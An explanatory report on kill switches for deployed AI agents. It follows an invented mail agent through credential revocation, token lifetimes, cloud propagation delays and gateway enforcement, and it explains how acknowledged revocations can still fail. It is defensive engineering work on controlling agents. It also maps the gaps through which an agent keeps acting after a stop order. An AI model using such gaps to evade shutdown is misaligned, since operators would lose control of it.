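# Kill switches for deployed AI agents: credentials, status records and running infrastructure

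## What a deployed agent consists of and what a kill command can stop

A kill switch is a control for quickly shutting down a process that someone believes is contributing to harm. In refineries and chemical plants, for example, safety systems halt production when they detect hazardous conditions. Policymakers have recently proposed requiring similar controls for artificial intelligence. *AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 guide by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes the proposed switches as ways to rapidly interrupt an AI system's operation or restrict the activity contributing to an ongoing incident.

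An AI agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses and carries out actions through tools, such as a function that sends an email or one that changes a database. A kill command tells the agent to stop acting and not restart by itself, and it comes from the agent's operator or a program that monitors the agent. Much of the difficulty is in preventing a restart, because engineers build most deployed software to restart after it fails.

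A deployed agent is hard to stop partly because it consists of several programs. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how people can interrupt agents, lists an orchestrator that drives the model, connectors through which it calls tools, and the services those connectors link to. A kill command has to reach all of them, and they often belong to different companies.

### The parts of the mail agent

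The example throughout is an invented mail agent that an online shop uses to write to customers. It sends five emails a second (300 a minute, or 18,000 an hour) through an email provider.

For each email, a loop (an ordinary program, also called a harness) takes the next customer from a queue and sends the customer's details to a model service, which is a language model that a model provider runs on its own computers. The model replies with the name of a tool and the inputs for it, in this case the tool for sending email, the text and the address. The loop passes this request to the email provider with a credential, which is a key, token or password that lets the agent use a service. The email provider checks the credential and accepts the email for delivery. That acceptance is an effect, meaning a change in the world outside the agent, and nothing the shop later does to the loop will undo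 it. The loop handles many emails at once, so a kill command will almost always arrive while some are in-flight actions, which have started but not finished.

The mail agent holds two credentials. It sends an access token with each request, and when that token expires after an hour, it can use a longer-lived refresh token to get a new one. The loop runs as a process inside a container, a sealed-off environment for one program, on a machine that the shop rents from a cloud company. A supervisor program restarts the loop whenever it exits, and a timer starts a new mailing every morning. The mail agent has also started a sub-agent, a second agent with its own loop, to do part of the work. The shop's dashboard uses a stored entry, the status record, to show the agent as running, stopped or killed.

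Real products have a similar structure. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service with three main parts: a session, which is a log of every event; a harness, which calls the model; and a sandbox, where the model can run code. Credentials for outside tools are stored in a separate vault, and a proxy fetches them when a call needs them, so the harness never handles them. Anthropic first put everything in one container and lost the session whenever that container failed. After Anthropic separated the parts, a container failure became a routine error, and the service could build a replacement from a standard recipe. If the harness crashes, a new one reads the log and resumes from the last event.

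Automatic recovery is good engineering, but it makes an agent harder to kill. A recovery mechanism treats a killed harness like a crashed one unless the operator has stored the order to stop where the mechanism checks. Engineers call this stored order the desired state. The observed state is what someone has checked is true. Much of what goes wrong in a shutdown is a gap between the desired and observed states.

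Control over the mail agent's parts is also divided. The shop controls the loop, the supervisor, the queue, the timer and the status record. The cloud company controls the physical machine and the interface through which the shop creates and deletes containers. The email provider decides whether a token still works for sending, and the model provider can stop answering the loop's calls. Some of these companies will act without a request from the shop. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, may pause a customer's email sending to protect the reputation of internet addresses shared with other customers.

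The division varies by product. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes a hosted service in which the customer defines the task, tools and guardrails while Anthropic runs the agent, so the customer no longer runs the loop. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents and found control fragmented across the field. In a typical case, a business builds its own agent with HubSpot's Breeze. The platform and the business jointly produce the deployed agent, and neither fully controls or sees what the other contributes. All the companies had limited control over external tools.

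### Six operations that people call a kill

Kelly's *AI Agent Kill Switches* divides stopping an agent into four jobs: ending the run, revoking the agent's authority, settling work already in progress, and dealing with any other agents it started. Each job happens in a different system and can fail by itself. Kelly wrote the article for a company that sells such controls, but the division follows from how agents work, not from the product.

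The buttons and commands available to operators do not match those jobs exactly. Six are in common use, and people call using any of them "killing" the agent. The table shows what each one does to the mail agent when used alone.

| Operation | What it ends | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | The loop takes no new customers from the queue | The process, both tokens, the queue and the emails in flight; a single command resumes the work |
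| Cancel the task | Today's mailing | An agent ready for its next task, and a timer that will supply one tomorrow morning |
| Revoke access | The provider's acceptance of new emails under the revoked credentials, once the provider enforces the change | A running loop that still calls the model and still costs money; any credential the operator overlooked; emails already accepted |
| Stop the process | The loop in its present container | The supervisor, which starts the loop again; both tokens; a sub-agent that runs elsewhere |
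| Delete the resource | The container or machine, with the files on it | Tokens that work from any other machine; a supervisor elsewhere that may order a new container |
| Mark as killed | Nothing, unless another program checks the status record before it acts | Everything |

Cancelling a job may not end it immediately. Apache Airflow, a program that schedules data jobs, has a connector for sending large batches of requests to Anthropic's models. Its *Source code for airflow.providers.anthropic.hooks.anthropic* treats a batch marked "canceling" as unfinished because the cancellation is still under way. An idle status doesn't show that work has finished either. According to Anthropic's *Session operations*, a session with the status "idle" is waiting for input, but a larger workflow may still be open. An operator who finds the mail agent idle therefore knows only that its loop is waiting.

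Revoking a credential means declaring it invalid before it expires. This is a smaller step than removing the agent's identity, the directory entry that entitles it to credentials. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) warns that an identity that has only been revoked may keep its registration and trust relationships, and calls this a dormant but persistent threat. Microsoft offers both steps in Entra, its identity service. Disabling an agent's identity blocks it from logging in but leaves every object in place. Deletion can start from the agent's template, which Microsoft calls a blueprint. This removes all the identities made from that blueprint, though an administrator can reverse it within 30 days. Disabling suits an investigation because it preserves the configuration, but an administrator, or an intruder with an administrator's rights, can switch the agent back on.

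Stopping the process or deleting the container does not revoke the credentials the agent holds. A process, task or credential that outlives the agent run that created it is called an orphan. Suppose the mail agent obtains a fresh access token at noon and the shop deletes its container a second later. If another program has a copy of the token and nobody revokes it, that program can send mail for almost an hour. At the agent's earlier rate, that is nearly 18,000 emails.

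None of the six operations involves telling the model to stop. A cooperative model would usually comply, but *The Law of Stop* concludes that instructions and training cannot reliably enforce a stop, which must rest on controls that the agent cannot alter, disable or circumvent. TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* likewise places the switch outside the model's reasoning loop. One natural place for it is a gateway, a checkpoint between agents and services that allows or refuses each request. A gateway can block the mail agent's next email regardless of what the model outputs, but it cannot block requests that bypass it.

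### How far a stop reaches

Any of these operations can be narrow or wide. For the mail agent, the narrowest useful stop covers one request, as when the gateway refuses a single email that quotes a wrong price. A wider stop covers one session, which here is today's mailing. A stop on the whole agent also has to cover tomorrow's timer and the sub-agent. An even wider stop covers every agent in the shop's account, which might include a refund agent that is working correctly.

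Email providers already offer this choice of scope. AWS's *Automatically pausing email sending* describes how to pause either all of an account's mail in one region or only the messages that use a particular configuration set, a label for grouping mail. If the shop has given the mail agent its own configuration set, it can stop the agent's mail while still sending password resets and order confirmations. According to AWS's *Automatically pausing email sending for a configuration set*, the narrower pause applies in a single region, so a customer that sends from several must set it up in each. The customer can also check the setting. A value of "false" for sending confirms that the provider has recorded the pause, but it doesn't show how many emails the provider accepted just before.

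Other systems make it harder to stop a single agent. According to Microsoft, agent identities in Entra have no credentials of their own and obtain tokens through a shared blueprint. Blocking the blueprint to stop one agent would therefore cut off every other agent that shares it. Of the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues examined, 20 had a documented way to pause or stop the agent. Four had none, although they run autonomously: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. Some business platforms only offered a choice between stopping all agents and withdrawing the deployment. Staufer and colleagues based these findings on public documents up to the end of 2025 and did not test whether the controls worked.

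In CSET's guide, Feldgoise and colleagues sort these choices into intervention levels, from the hardware under an AI system up to the software and networks through which it acts. Each level has one or more intervention owners, the parties with technical control of the switch, who need not be the company that developed or owns the technology. The intervention actions at each level range from narrow to broad. On the network, an owner can block one internet address or cut the connections between many. In the infrastructure, an owner can disconnect one chip or an entire data centre. Feldgoise and colleagues acknowledge that the levels only roughly match how AI systems are layered, but identifying the owners is useful because it shows whom to contact to stop an agent. For the mail agent, those contacts include at least the shop's own engineers, the cloud company, the email provider and the model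 provider.

A stop at the model provider can affect far more users than intended. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying. Its other models stayed available. Global access to Fable 5 returned about two weeks later (Fortune, 2026). If the mail agent had depended on Fable 5, it would have stopped composing emails that evening, along with every other agent that relied solely on that model. But the mail agent's container, tokens and timer would have survived, and a loop instructed to fall back on another model would have kept sending.

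A wide stop can cause enough damage to justify not ordering one. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports the legal scholar Noam Kolt's observation that terminating an agent may be impractical where it would cause significant economic loss, and that a stop may require intervening on each sub-agent separately. Microsoft advises administrators to run a blocking policy in report-only mode first to see its impact before enforcing it. Such a trial is of little use during an incident, so an operator has to run it beforehand.

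An operator who wants a narrow stop must know everywhere the agent can act, and this knowledge goes out of date. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends a registration record for each agent that names its owner, operator, permitted tools, memory stores and right to create sub-agents. The paper also describes how such a record becomes inaccurate when an agent approved to read a calendar later gains access to email or payments without anyone deploying new code. A stop designed for the calendar agent would not block the payments. A wide stop requires less knowledge but disrupts more legitimate work. For the mail agent, the shop would probably do best to pause the agent's configuration set first, which stops most of the harm without blocking password resets, and then work through the remaining parts.

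### When the operator may say that the agent has stopped

Feldgoise and colleagues suggest that anyone issuing a shutdown order should answer where the incident originates, which intervention will halt it with the least disruption, who owns that intervention and how to reach them, and how to evaluate and verify the result. The guide leaves the last question open.

Suppose the shop gives its kill command at noon. By 12:01, the cloud company has confirmed that the container is gone, the email provider has acknowledged the revocation, and the dashboard shows "killed". Each report may be accurate about its own part, but the sub-agent may still hold its own token, the supervisor may be building a new container, and a few emails may be waiting for the provider's answer. The shop wants quiescence, meaning that the authority it has withdrawn can no longer cause any new effect. One way to approach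 it is a fence, a rule at the receiving service that refuses every request issued under authority older than the kill. A fence at the email provider would stop late requests from the loop, the sub-agent and any copied token, but only at that provider. To say that the whole agent has stopped, the operator needs a standard that specifies what must be true of all the parts together and what it must check first.

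## Revoking the agent's credentials and its ability to send

Of the six operations that people call a kill, only revoking access also works against a copied token, because the email provider enforces it. How soon it takes effect depends on the kind of token. The provider may refuse the next email, or the agent can keep sending for an hour after the shop receives confirmation of the revocation.

### What follows a revocation request

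Many services issue tokens under OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets a program use part of an account without the account's password. An authorization server issues the tokens, and a resource server receives the requests that carry them. For the mail agent, the resource server is the email provider's sending interface.

Suppose an engineer at the shop revokes the access token at noon. The engineer's software sends the token to the authorization server's revocation endpoint, a web address for such requests. The authorization server marks the token invalid in its own records and confirms the revocation to the engineer's software, but the resource server has received nothing. A fifth of a second later, the agent tries to send its next email with the same token. Whether the email goes out depends on the token's format.

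A reference token is a string with no meaning of its own, so the resource server has to look it up at the authorization server's introspection endpoint, which returns whether the token is active and what it permits. After the noon revocation, the endpoint returns "inactive", and the provider refuses to send the email.

A self-contained token needs no lookup. It is usually a JSON Web Token (JWT), a short text that lists the permissions and expiry time and carries the authorization server's digital signature. The resource server checks the signature against a public key, reads the expiry time and accepts the email without contacting the authorization server, so a revoked token keeps working until it expires. ERNW's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), an analysis by a security company, points out that an OAuth revocation request reaches only the authorization server, so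 it works only if the resource server looks up tokens there. A draft standard would have let resource servers poll lists of revoked tokens, but it expired without being adopted.

Speed is the main reason for accepting this weakness. Microsoft's Entra issues self-contained tokens and supports neither endpoint. According to ERNW, Microsoft justifies this by saying that an extra network request for every call adds too much overhead and does not scale. Subramanian and Sengupta (2026), in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, consider the delay of an online check acceptable in most cases. They call revocation extremely hard or even impossible when the receiver validates a token entirely offline. They are probably right about the mail agent, because it already waits for a language model to write each email and one more lookup would hardly slow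 it.

A less demanding compromise is to keep self-contained tokens but shorten their lifetimes. Subramanian and Sengupta suggest about five minutes, in which the mail agent could still send 1,500 emails. Microsoft tried shorter lifetimes and found that they made its services less reliable and less pleasant to use without eliminating the risk.

Microsoft sends revocation events from Entra to the resource servers, a method it calls continuous access evaluation (CAE). A resource server that receives one refuses the token even if its signature is valid and it hasn't expired. This closes the gap, but only in the few places where it applies. ERNW requested tokens for hundreds of Microsoft's own services and could inspect 740 of them. Only 33, about 4.5%, carried the mark that shows CAE support. Azure Resource Manager, through which customers create and delete cloud resources, showed no sign of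 support, and neither did Azure's store for keys and passwords.

The program requesting a token must also request a CAE token specifically. ERNW saw Microsoft's own applications regularly request ordinary tokens from services that supported CAE tokens. Fabian Bader, whose earlier tests ERNW cites, found that some ordinary tokens also stopped working early after an administrator disabled or deleted the account. However, he ran only one series of measurements.

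Early revocation is even more limited for software that signs in as itself, as many agents do. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, it works only for requests to Microsoft Graph, the common interface to Microsoft 365 data. It happens when an administrator disables or deletes the software's identity, or when Entra rates that identity as high risk. It doesn't cover managed identities, which Azure assigns to a customer's resources.

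Because CAE relies on events to end access, Microsoft lets CAE tokens last up to 28 hours. If the mail agent held such a token and the event never arrived, it could send 504,000 emails before the token expired. ERNW found the longer lifetime on only seven of the 33 services, and reports that setting any sign-in frequency in the access policy returns the lifetime to between 60 and 90 minutes.

### Refresh tokens and static keys

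Revoking only the mail agent's access token may block just one email before normal service resumes, because the agent also holds a refresh token. According to Microsoft, when Entra's authorization server receives a refresh token, it re-evaluates its policies and, if the holder is still authorized, issues a new access token and a new refresh token.

If only the refresh token is revoked, the agent can't renew its access token but can keep using the current one until it expires. The same happens in Entra when an administrator disables a user's account and revokes the user's sessions without CAE in force. ERNW puts the remaining gap at up to 90 minutes, in which the mail agent could send 27,000 emails.

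The shop has to revoke both the refresh token and the access token, and it should revoke the refresh token first. Otherwise, the loop may exchange the refresh token for a new access token that is not on the engineer's list. Even if the refresh token is revoked first, a renewal already under way during the kill can still produce a new access token.

A static key, such as the long password-like string that many email services give to developers, has no renewal step and usually no expiry date. The service checks the key against its records on each request, so deleting it can work quickly, but finding every program that uses it is difficult. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes such keys as bearer secrets, which work for whoever has them, and rates their revocation as "manual, irregular". It adds that the receiving service cannot distinguish the intended agent from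 a compromised one with the same key. If the shop's order system shares the mail agent's key, deleting the key also stops order confirmations, so an operator may hesitate to do it. Giving each agent its own key lets the operator cut off the mail agent without interrupting the order system.

### Amazon's cut-off time for temporary credentials

Cloud companies also issue temporary credentials, which programs use to create machines, read files or send email through the company's own service. On AWS, these credentials last between 15 minutes and 36 hours, with a default of 12 hours for a session, according to AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials*. In 12 hours, the mail agent could send 216,000 emails at its current rate.

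AWS checks a temporary credential's permissions at every request, so a customer can remove everything the credential allows while the credential itself stays valid. This mechanism fits two descriptions in AWS's documentation that appear to contradict each other. *Permissions for temporary security credentials* states that these credentials cannot be revoked before they expire, while AWS elsewhere tells customers that they can revoke them.

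The customer revokes the agent's credentials through a role, a set of permissions that a program takes on for one session. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* describes the procedure. An operator opens the role and chooses "Revoke active sessions", and AWS attaches a policy to the role that denies every action to any session that began before a set time. AWS sets that time about 30 seconds in the future because the policy takes a moment to spread, and a program might obtain a new session in the meantime. The policy applies regardless of which machine sends the request.

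Revoking a role's sessions does not block sessions that begin after the cut-off. Suppose the mail agent sends through AWS using such a role, and the operator revokes its sessions at noon. If the supervisor restarts the loop at 12:00:10, AWS refuses the new session too. If the supervisor tries again at 12:00:40, the loop gets a session that began after the cut-off, and it can send. AWS built the procedure to force legitimate users to obtain fresh credentials after a leak, and allowing later sessions suits that purpose. To keep an agent stopped, the operator also has to deny the role all permissions or prevent the agent from assuming it.

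A denial for the whole role stops every program that shares it. AWS lets customers target a denial more narrowly, for instance at one session's source identity, a label that the customer can have the program set when it takes on the role. The program can't change the label afterwards, and the label carries over if the program uses its session to take on another role, so the denial can follow the agent from role to role. A session's name is less dependable for this because it can change each time the agent takes on another role.

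Several details can defeat an operator who tries this for the first time during an incident:

- The cut-off does not affect requests that a program signs with a user's long-term key, because only temporary credentials carry an issue time.
- Removing a permission from the role may not be enough, since a resource can have its own policy that grants access. An explicit denial overrides that grant.
- The operator needs the right to attach policies to the role. An engineer on night duty who lacks it has no switch to use.

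### How long the change takes

Cloud companies keep access rules on many computers, and a change takes time to reach them all. Google Cloud's *Access change propagation* warns that, until it does, a program may still be able to use a role that an administrator has just revoked. The delay depends on how the administrator makes the change. At Google, an edit to a policy usually takes effect in about two minutes, but removing a program from a group that the policy names can take hours. Google notes that removals generally spread more slowly than additions.

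Revocation times also vary in Azure. Sumarigo-MSFT (2024), a Microsoft employee answering a customer's question, said that removing a role can take up to ten minutes, but that changes to a managed identity's group or role can take several hours because Azure's back-end services cache data on these identities for around 24 hours.

The table gives the published times. The last column shows how many emails the mail agent could send if that change were the only way to stop it.

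| Change | Published time to take effect | Emails at five a second |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a permission policy, AWS | A few minutes | 300 for each minute |
| Edit an access policy, Google Cloud | Typically 2 minutes, potentially 7 or longer | 600 to 2,100 or more |
| Remove a group member, Google Cloud | Typically several minutes, potentially hours or longer | 18,000 for each hour |
| Remove a role in Azure, Sumarigo-MSFT | Up to 10 minutes | Up to 3,000 |
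| Send a CAE revocation event, Microsoft | Near real time, but up to 15 minutes | Up to 4,500 |
| Change group membership or an access policy in Entra, Microsoft | Up to a day | Up to 432,000 |

Microsoft has cut the last of these delays to two hours for some policy updates. When a change can't wait, it advises administrators to revoke the user's sessions as well.

Measured times for CAE are mostly shorter than Microsoft's 15-minute figure. ERNW triggered each documented event three times and sent a request every ten seconds until the service refused it. SharePoint and Teams usually refused within 10 to 40 seconds. Exchange Online, which handles mail, was consistently the slowest and often took up to five minutes, even after an administrator had revoked the user's tokens. In five minutes, the mail agent would send 1,500 emails. Microsoft Graph took anywhere from a few seconds to several minutes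 for the same event. Three trials per event are too few for a reliable average, but they show that an operator can't count on a fast refusal.

Rules about network location were an exception, and ERNW measured no delay for them in any trial. The resource server already holds the list of permitted addresses and can see where a request comes from, so it doesn't need to wait for a message.

AWS's *Troubleshoot IAM* advises customers to verify that a change has spread before anything important depends on it. The shop can use ERNW's method and keep sending a harmless request with the old token until the provider refuses it. The kill is incomplete if any request is accepted, and even after a refusal, other servers may still accept the token.

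### Three places to cut off email

The shop can stop the mail itself in more than one place, and the bluntest is the provider account. A pause there, such as the AWS setting for a whole region or for one group of messages, stops new mail whichever token the sender presents. The shop doesn't have to find every credential first, so the account is the best place to start when nobody is sure what has leaked.

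If an agent sends email through a company's own mailboxes, an administrator can revoke its permission to use them. In Microsoft 365 this permission is Mail.Send, which lets an application send on behalf of any mailbox, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026). An agent with this permission could email customers in the managing director's name.

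Removing the Mail.Send permission may not stop an agent that already has a token. Entra tokens contain their permissions, so a token issued before the removal still lists Mail.Send. Microsoft's list of revocation events doesn't include removing a role, and ERNW leaves open whether the removal takes effect before the token expires. Disabling the application's service principal, its entry in the customer's directory, is the better choice because Microsoft lists that event for Graph.

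An administrator can also mark the application as compromised. Office 365 for IT Pros explains that Entra then revokes the application's access and forces a new sign-in, and that a separate policy can block applications marked as risky. An agent needs this policy even more than a human user does. A forced sign-in may delay an intruder who has only a stolen token, but an agent with its own stored secret can sign in again on its own.

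The third place to stop the agent's mail is a gateway between the agent and the provider, which can block one agent without affecting the others. It works best if the agent never receives the provider's real credential. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* describes a gateway that checks a detailed agent token and exchanges it for the simple key that an older service expects. The shop can then block the mail agent at the gateway and keep the provider's key in place for its other programs. This protection fails if the key has leaked or if the provider accepts requests that don't come through the gateway. A company with many gateways also has to apply the block at all of them.

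None of these measures recalls an email that the provider has already accepted. The provider checks the agent's authority when it accepts the message, and can then deliver its own copy without anything more from the agent. Pausing the account might also hold back messages in the provider's outgoing queue, but revoking a token gives the provider no reason to hold them. Before an incident, the shop should get a written answer from the provider on whether pausing the account stops queued messages. Until it has one, it should count every accepted email as sent.

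### How many emails get out after a revocation

*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026), by an engineer at the identity company Okta, treats a token as a cached copy of a permission. When the permission changes on the authorization server, the agent can continue to carry out operations that are no longer authorized until its copy is updated. The paper gives an upper bound on the number of these operations for four methods of updating the copy.

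When the authorization server broadcasts a revocation immediately, the agent keeps working until the message arrives. The number of operations it can perform in that time is at most its rate of operation multiplied by the network delay. With a check on use, the revocation also has to wait for the next check, so the limit is the rate multiplied by the sum of the network delay and the check delay. If the agent stops only when its token expires, the limit is the rate multiplied by the token's lifetime.

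The remaining method limits a token by number of operations instead of by time. Each token allows *n* operations, after which the agent has to request another. If the shop revokes the agent's authority, the agent can still carry out the operations left on its current token, at most *n*, before the authorization server refuses to renew it. A faster agent may use up those operations sooner, but it can't carry out more of them.

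Parakhin tested the formulas in a simulation that divides time into ticks. One simulated sales agent carried out 100 operations per tick, and its authority ended at tick 0. The table compares the results with the mail agent's figures, which assume a five-second broadcast, a check every 60 seconds for check-on-use, a one-hour token for expiry, and a token valid for 50 emails.

| Method | Upper bound | Parakhin's simulation | Mail agent |
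|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast | rate × network delay | 100 × 5 = 500 | 5 × 5 = 25 |
| Check on use | rate × (network delay + check delay) | 100 × (1 + 23) = 2,400 | 5 × (5 + 60) = 325 |
| Expiry | rate × lifetime | 100 × 60 = 6,000 | 5 × 3,600 = 18,000 |
| Limited uses | *n* | 50 | 50 |

For the mail agent, the broadcast gives the lower bound, 25 emails against 50 for the use limit. The two bounds are equal when the sending rate multiplied by the delay equals the number of uses. With a five-second delay and a 50-use token, that happens at ten emails a second, and above that rate the use limit gives the lower bound. With a 25-use token, the bounds would be equal at five emails a second, the mail agent's actual rate.

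These are worst cases. If the kill comes at a random point in the token's life, the agent will on average have half its allowance left, or about 25 emails with a 50-use token and 9,000 with a one-hour token. The stronger argument for limiting uses is that a counter needs no message, so it still works when the broadcast fails. With a one-hour token, a lost message leaves the agent free to send until the token expires. The shop could use both methods and rely on the counter only when the broadcast was late or lost.

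The simulation offers less support than its exact results suggest. All ten runs of the sales scenario gave identical numbers because the agent worked at a constant rate, so the match shows that the program follows the formulas but is no evidence about real networks. The comparison is also uneven because the check-on-use figure assumes a network delay of one tick, while the broadcast figure assumes five. With a delay of five ticks in both, check-on-use would have allowed 2,800 operations.

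The methods also ranked differently across scenarios. In a simulated bank where ten slower agents passed authority down a chain, the broadcast let through 14.9 unauthorized operations on average, and 60-use tokens let through 32.3. Plain expiry let through only 29.9, because the tokens happened to expire 20 ticks after the revocation. In a third scenario, where the system revoked authority after detecting a burst of unusual activity, check-on-use let through about 11 operations and the broadcast let through 108.

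Parakhin states the limit of *n* operations per capability, meaning each separate permission an agent holds. If the mail agent and its sub-agent each had a 50-use token, they could send 100 emails between them. The limit also covers only the number of operations, not the harm they do, so a compromised agent could use its last 50 to send the most damaging messages available.

Parakhin's published algorithm keeps the count of token uses in the agent's own record, but in a real system the provider or a gateway would have to keep it, since a compromised agent could ignore its own limit. The mail agent would also need a new 50-use token every ten seconds, or 360 an hour, so if the authorization server failed, legitimate mail would stop within ten seconds. Some operators would consider that a fault, but it is the safer way for a kill switch to fail.

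### Revoking an identity and removing it

Revoking an agent's token, even quickly, may stop the agent only until it requests a new one, because its registration can remain in place. When the timer starts the next morning's mailing, the loop signs in with its stored secret and receives a valid token.

*Identity Management for Agentic AI*, published by the OpenID Foundation in October 2025, calls the removal of an identity de-provisioning. In a company, de-provisioning an agent would begin with a delete command to the central identity service. The paper points to a draft extension that would give agents their own type of entry in SCIM, a standard for creating and deleting accounts across many systems. Deleting the entry should invalidate every credential that depends on it. The identity service then has to notify the other systems so they remove the agent from their access lists, and someone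 has to transfer or shut down whatever the agent owned. If a system misses the notice, an old permission remains there without an owner.

Removing an agent is slower than revoking its credentials and harder to undo, so it is a poor first response. The review *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* proposes four states for an agent's identity: registered, active, suspended and retired. It separates revocation from deletion so that audit records are kept and investigators can still trace an action to the agent that took it.

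For the mail agent, the shop would revoke both tokens and suspend the identity in the same minute, because without the suspension the authorization server would accept the agent's sign-in the next morning. The shop could delete the registration after finding out what the agent had sent, which token it had used, and whether anyone else had a copy of the secret.

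## Why an acknowledged revocation may not be enforced

A gateway often keeps its own copy of an agent's permissions so that it doesn't have to query the authorization server on every request. A revoked permission can therefore still work at any gateway whose copy hasn't been updated.

Suppose the shop sends the mail agent's email through eight gateways, four in each of two data centres. Each data centre has a receiver, a program that accepts revocation messages and passes them to the four gateways there. The shop revokes the agent's permission to send, and both receivers confirm receipt. But in one data centre the connection between the receiver and its gateways is down, so those four gateways keep accepting the agent's requests. If the agent spreads its mail evenly across the gateways, 150 emails a minute still go out, even though the shop's delivery log records both revocation messages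 as delivered.

In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) built a system with this fault and counted what got through. They wanted to know what evidence an operator needs before calling a revocation complete.

### Six stages from the order to its effect

Liu and colleagues divide the path into six stages, C0 to C5. The table follows the shop's revocation through them.

| Stage | What has happened | Who can confirm it |
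|---|---|---|
| C0, recorded | The authorization server has recorded the revocation | The authorization server |
| C1, queued | The transmitter, which sends out revocation messages, has saved a signed message for delivery | The transmitter |
| C2, acknowledged | The receiver has replied that it got the message | The transmitter |
| C3, stored | The receiver has verified the message and saved it | The receiver |
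| C4, enforced | Every gateway has saved a rule that refuses the agent, and has issued a receipt | Each of the eight gateways |
| C5, effects prevented | No email from the agent has got out through any gateway during a set period | The email provider |

The evidence for C5 has to come from outside the gateways, because a faulty gateway could log an email as refused even though it was sent. For the mail agent, the natural source is the email provider's record of the messages it accepted.

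A revocation is complete if the authorization server has recorded it, every gateway has enforced it, and no forbidden effect has come through any gateway during the observation period. In symbols:

Complete(e, W) = C0(e) ∧ ∀g ∈ G(e): [C4(g, e) ∧ C5(g, e, W)]

Here *e* is the revoked permission, *G(e)* is the set of gateways that might accept it, *g* is any one of those gateways, and *W* is the observation period. The sign ∧ means "and", and ∀ means "for every".

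The rule leaves out C1, C2 and C3 because once a gateway refuses the agent, it doesn't matter how the order reached that gateway. The rule requires both C4 and C5 because an idle agent causes no effects even if no gateway has enforced the order, and a gateway can issue a receipt while the provider is still processing an email that the gateway let through earlier.

A verdict of "complete" covers only the gateways on the operator's list, the calls that the operator chose to watch, and the period *W*. It wouldn't cover a ninth gateway that the shop forgot to list, or the next morning's mailing if the period ends at 12:10.

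### Why delivery records cannot settle the question

Liu and colleagues prove that if a message can go missing after the receiver has stored it, even close study of the delivery records cannot replace collecting eight receipts.

Two revocations can have identical records up to C3, showing that the authorization server recorded the order, the transmitter queued it, and the receivers acknowledged and stored it. One succeeds because all eight gateways then refuse the agent, so no more email goes out. The other fails because one gateway never gets the order and lets one email through.

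A test that reads only the records up to C3 gets the same input in both cases, so it must return the same result. It therefore either reports the failed revocation as complete or fails to recognise the successful one. More detailed logs of the same four stages wouldn't help, because the two cases differ only in what happens afterwards.

To establish that an acknowledged revocation is enforced, the operator can collect evidence from C4 and C5 or build the system so that a stronger assumption holds. For example, the system could ensure that every stored message reaches every gateway within a known time, or that a gateway refuses all requests when it can't get updates.

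Liu and colleagues also wrote a monitor that applies their rule. The operator registers the gateways, the calls and the observation period beforehand and can't change them later. The monitor reports that the revocation is complete within those bounds, that only some gateways have enforced it, that evidence is missing, or that a call took effect despite the revocation. A late receipt never cancels a violation, because it can't undo an effect such as a sent email.

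Liu and colleagues compared the monitor with two simpler tests on eight prepared cases, only one of which was a complete revocation. A test that accepted the receiver's storage as proof wrongly passed all seven of the others, and a test that accepted gateway receipts wrongly passed five. The monitor made no errors, but it had an advantage because they had designed the cases to check it. The comparison illustrates the kinds of mistake an operator could make, but not how often they happen.

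### What a "success" reply confirms

The OpenID Foundation (2025) has approved standards that let different companies exchange revocation events, as Microsoft's services do among themselves. *OpenID Shared Signals Framework Specification 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Cappalli and colleagues, 2025) defines how a transmitter and a receiver set up a stream of events. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (CAEP) (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines the events, including "session revoked". Each event travels as a security event token, a message reporting that something has happened. Despite its name, the token doesn't grant access to a service.

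The transmitter can push an event to the receiver or wait for the receiver to ask for it. *Push-Based Security Event Token (SET) Delivery Using HTTP*, by Backman, Jones and colleagues, tells a receiver to reply with the code 202 immediately after validating and storing a pushed event, and to leave further processing for later so that the transmitter doesn't have to wait. *Poll-Based Security Event Token (SET) Delivery Using HTTP*, a companion standard by the same group, likewise advises a receiver to acknowledge an event before acting on it. A receiver that follows either standard will therefore usually report success before any gateway has changed.

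The acknowledgement also ends the transmitter's responsibility for delivering the event. Under the polling standard, the transmitter may then discard the event, and under the push standard, the receiver can't count on getting it again. If the receiver fails to pass the revocation to its gateways, nothing prompts the transmitter to resend the event.

Neither standard obliges the receiver to cut off access. Both state that these events "are not commands", and a receiver may ignore those that aren't relevant to it. The Shared Signals Framework leaves it to each deployment whether an event is only information or an order the receiver must enforce. The "session revoked" event can include a time, a reason and the kind of party that started the revocation, but it has no field for requesting proof of enforcement. *CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Deshpande and Schreiber, 2026),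 a July 2026 draft on compatibility between products, requires products that handle session revocation to support the event and include a reason, but it doesn't require a report that access has ended.

A separate proposal, *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026), describes a single request for an authorization server to revoke all of a user's tokens. The server must revoke refresh tokens, but revoking access tokens is optional because self-contained ones may be impossible to recall. A 204 response means only that the process has begun, and the server does not have to send a notice when it finishes. The proposal expired in August 2026 and has no formal standing at the IETF, the body that publishes many internet standards.

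| Reply | What the operator may conclude | What the operator still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Code 202 for a pushed event | The receiver has validated and stored the event (C3) | Whether any gateway refuses the agent |
| Acknowledgement of a polled event | The receiver has validated and kept the event (C3) | Whether any gateway refuses the agent |
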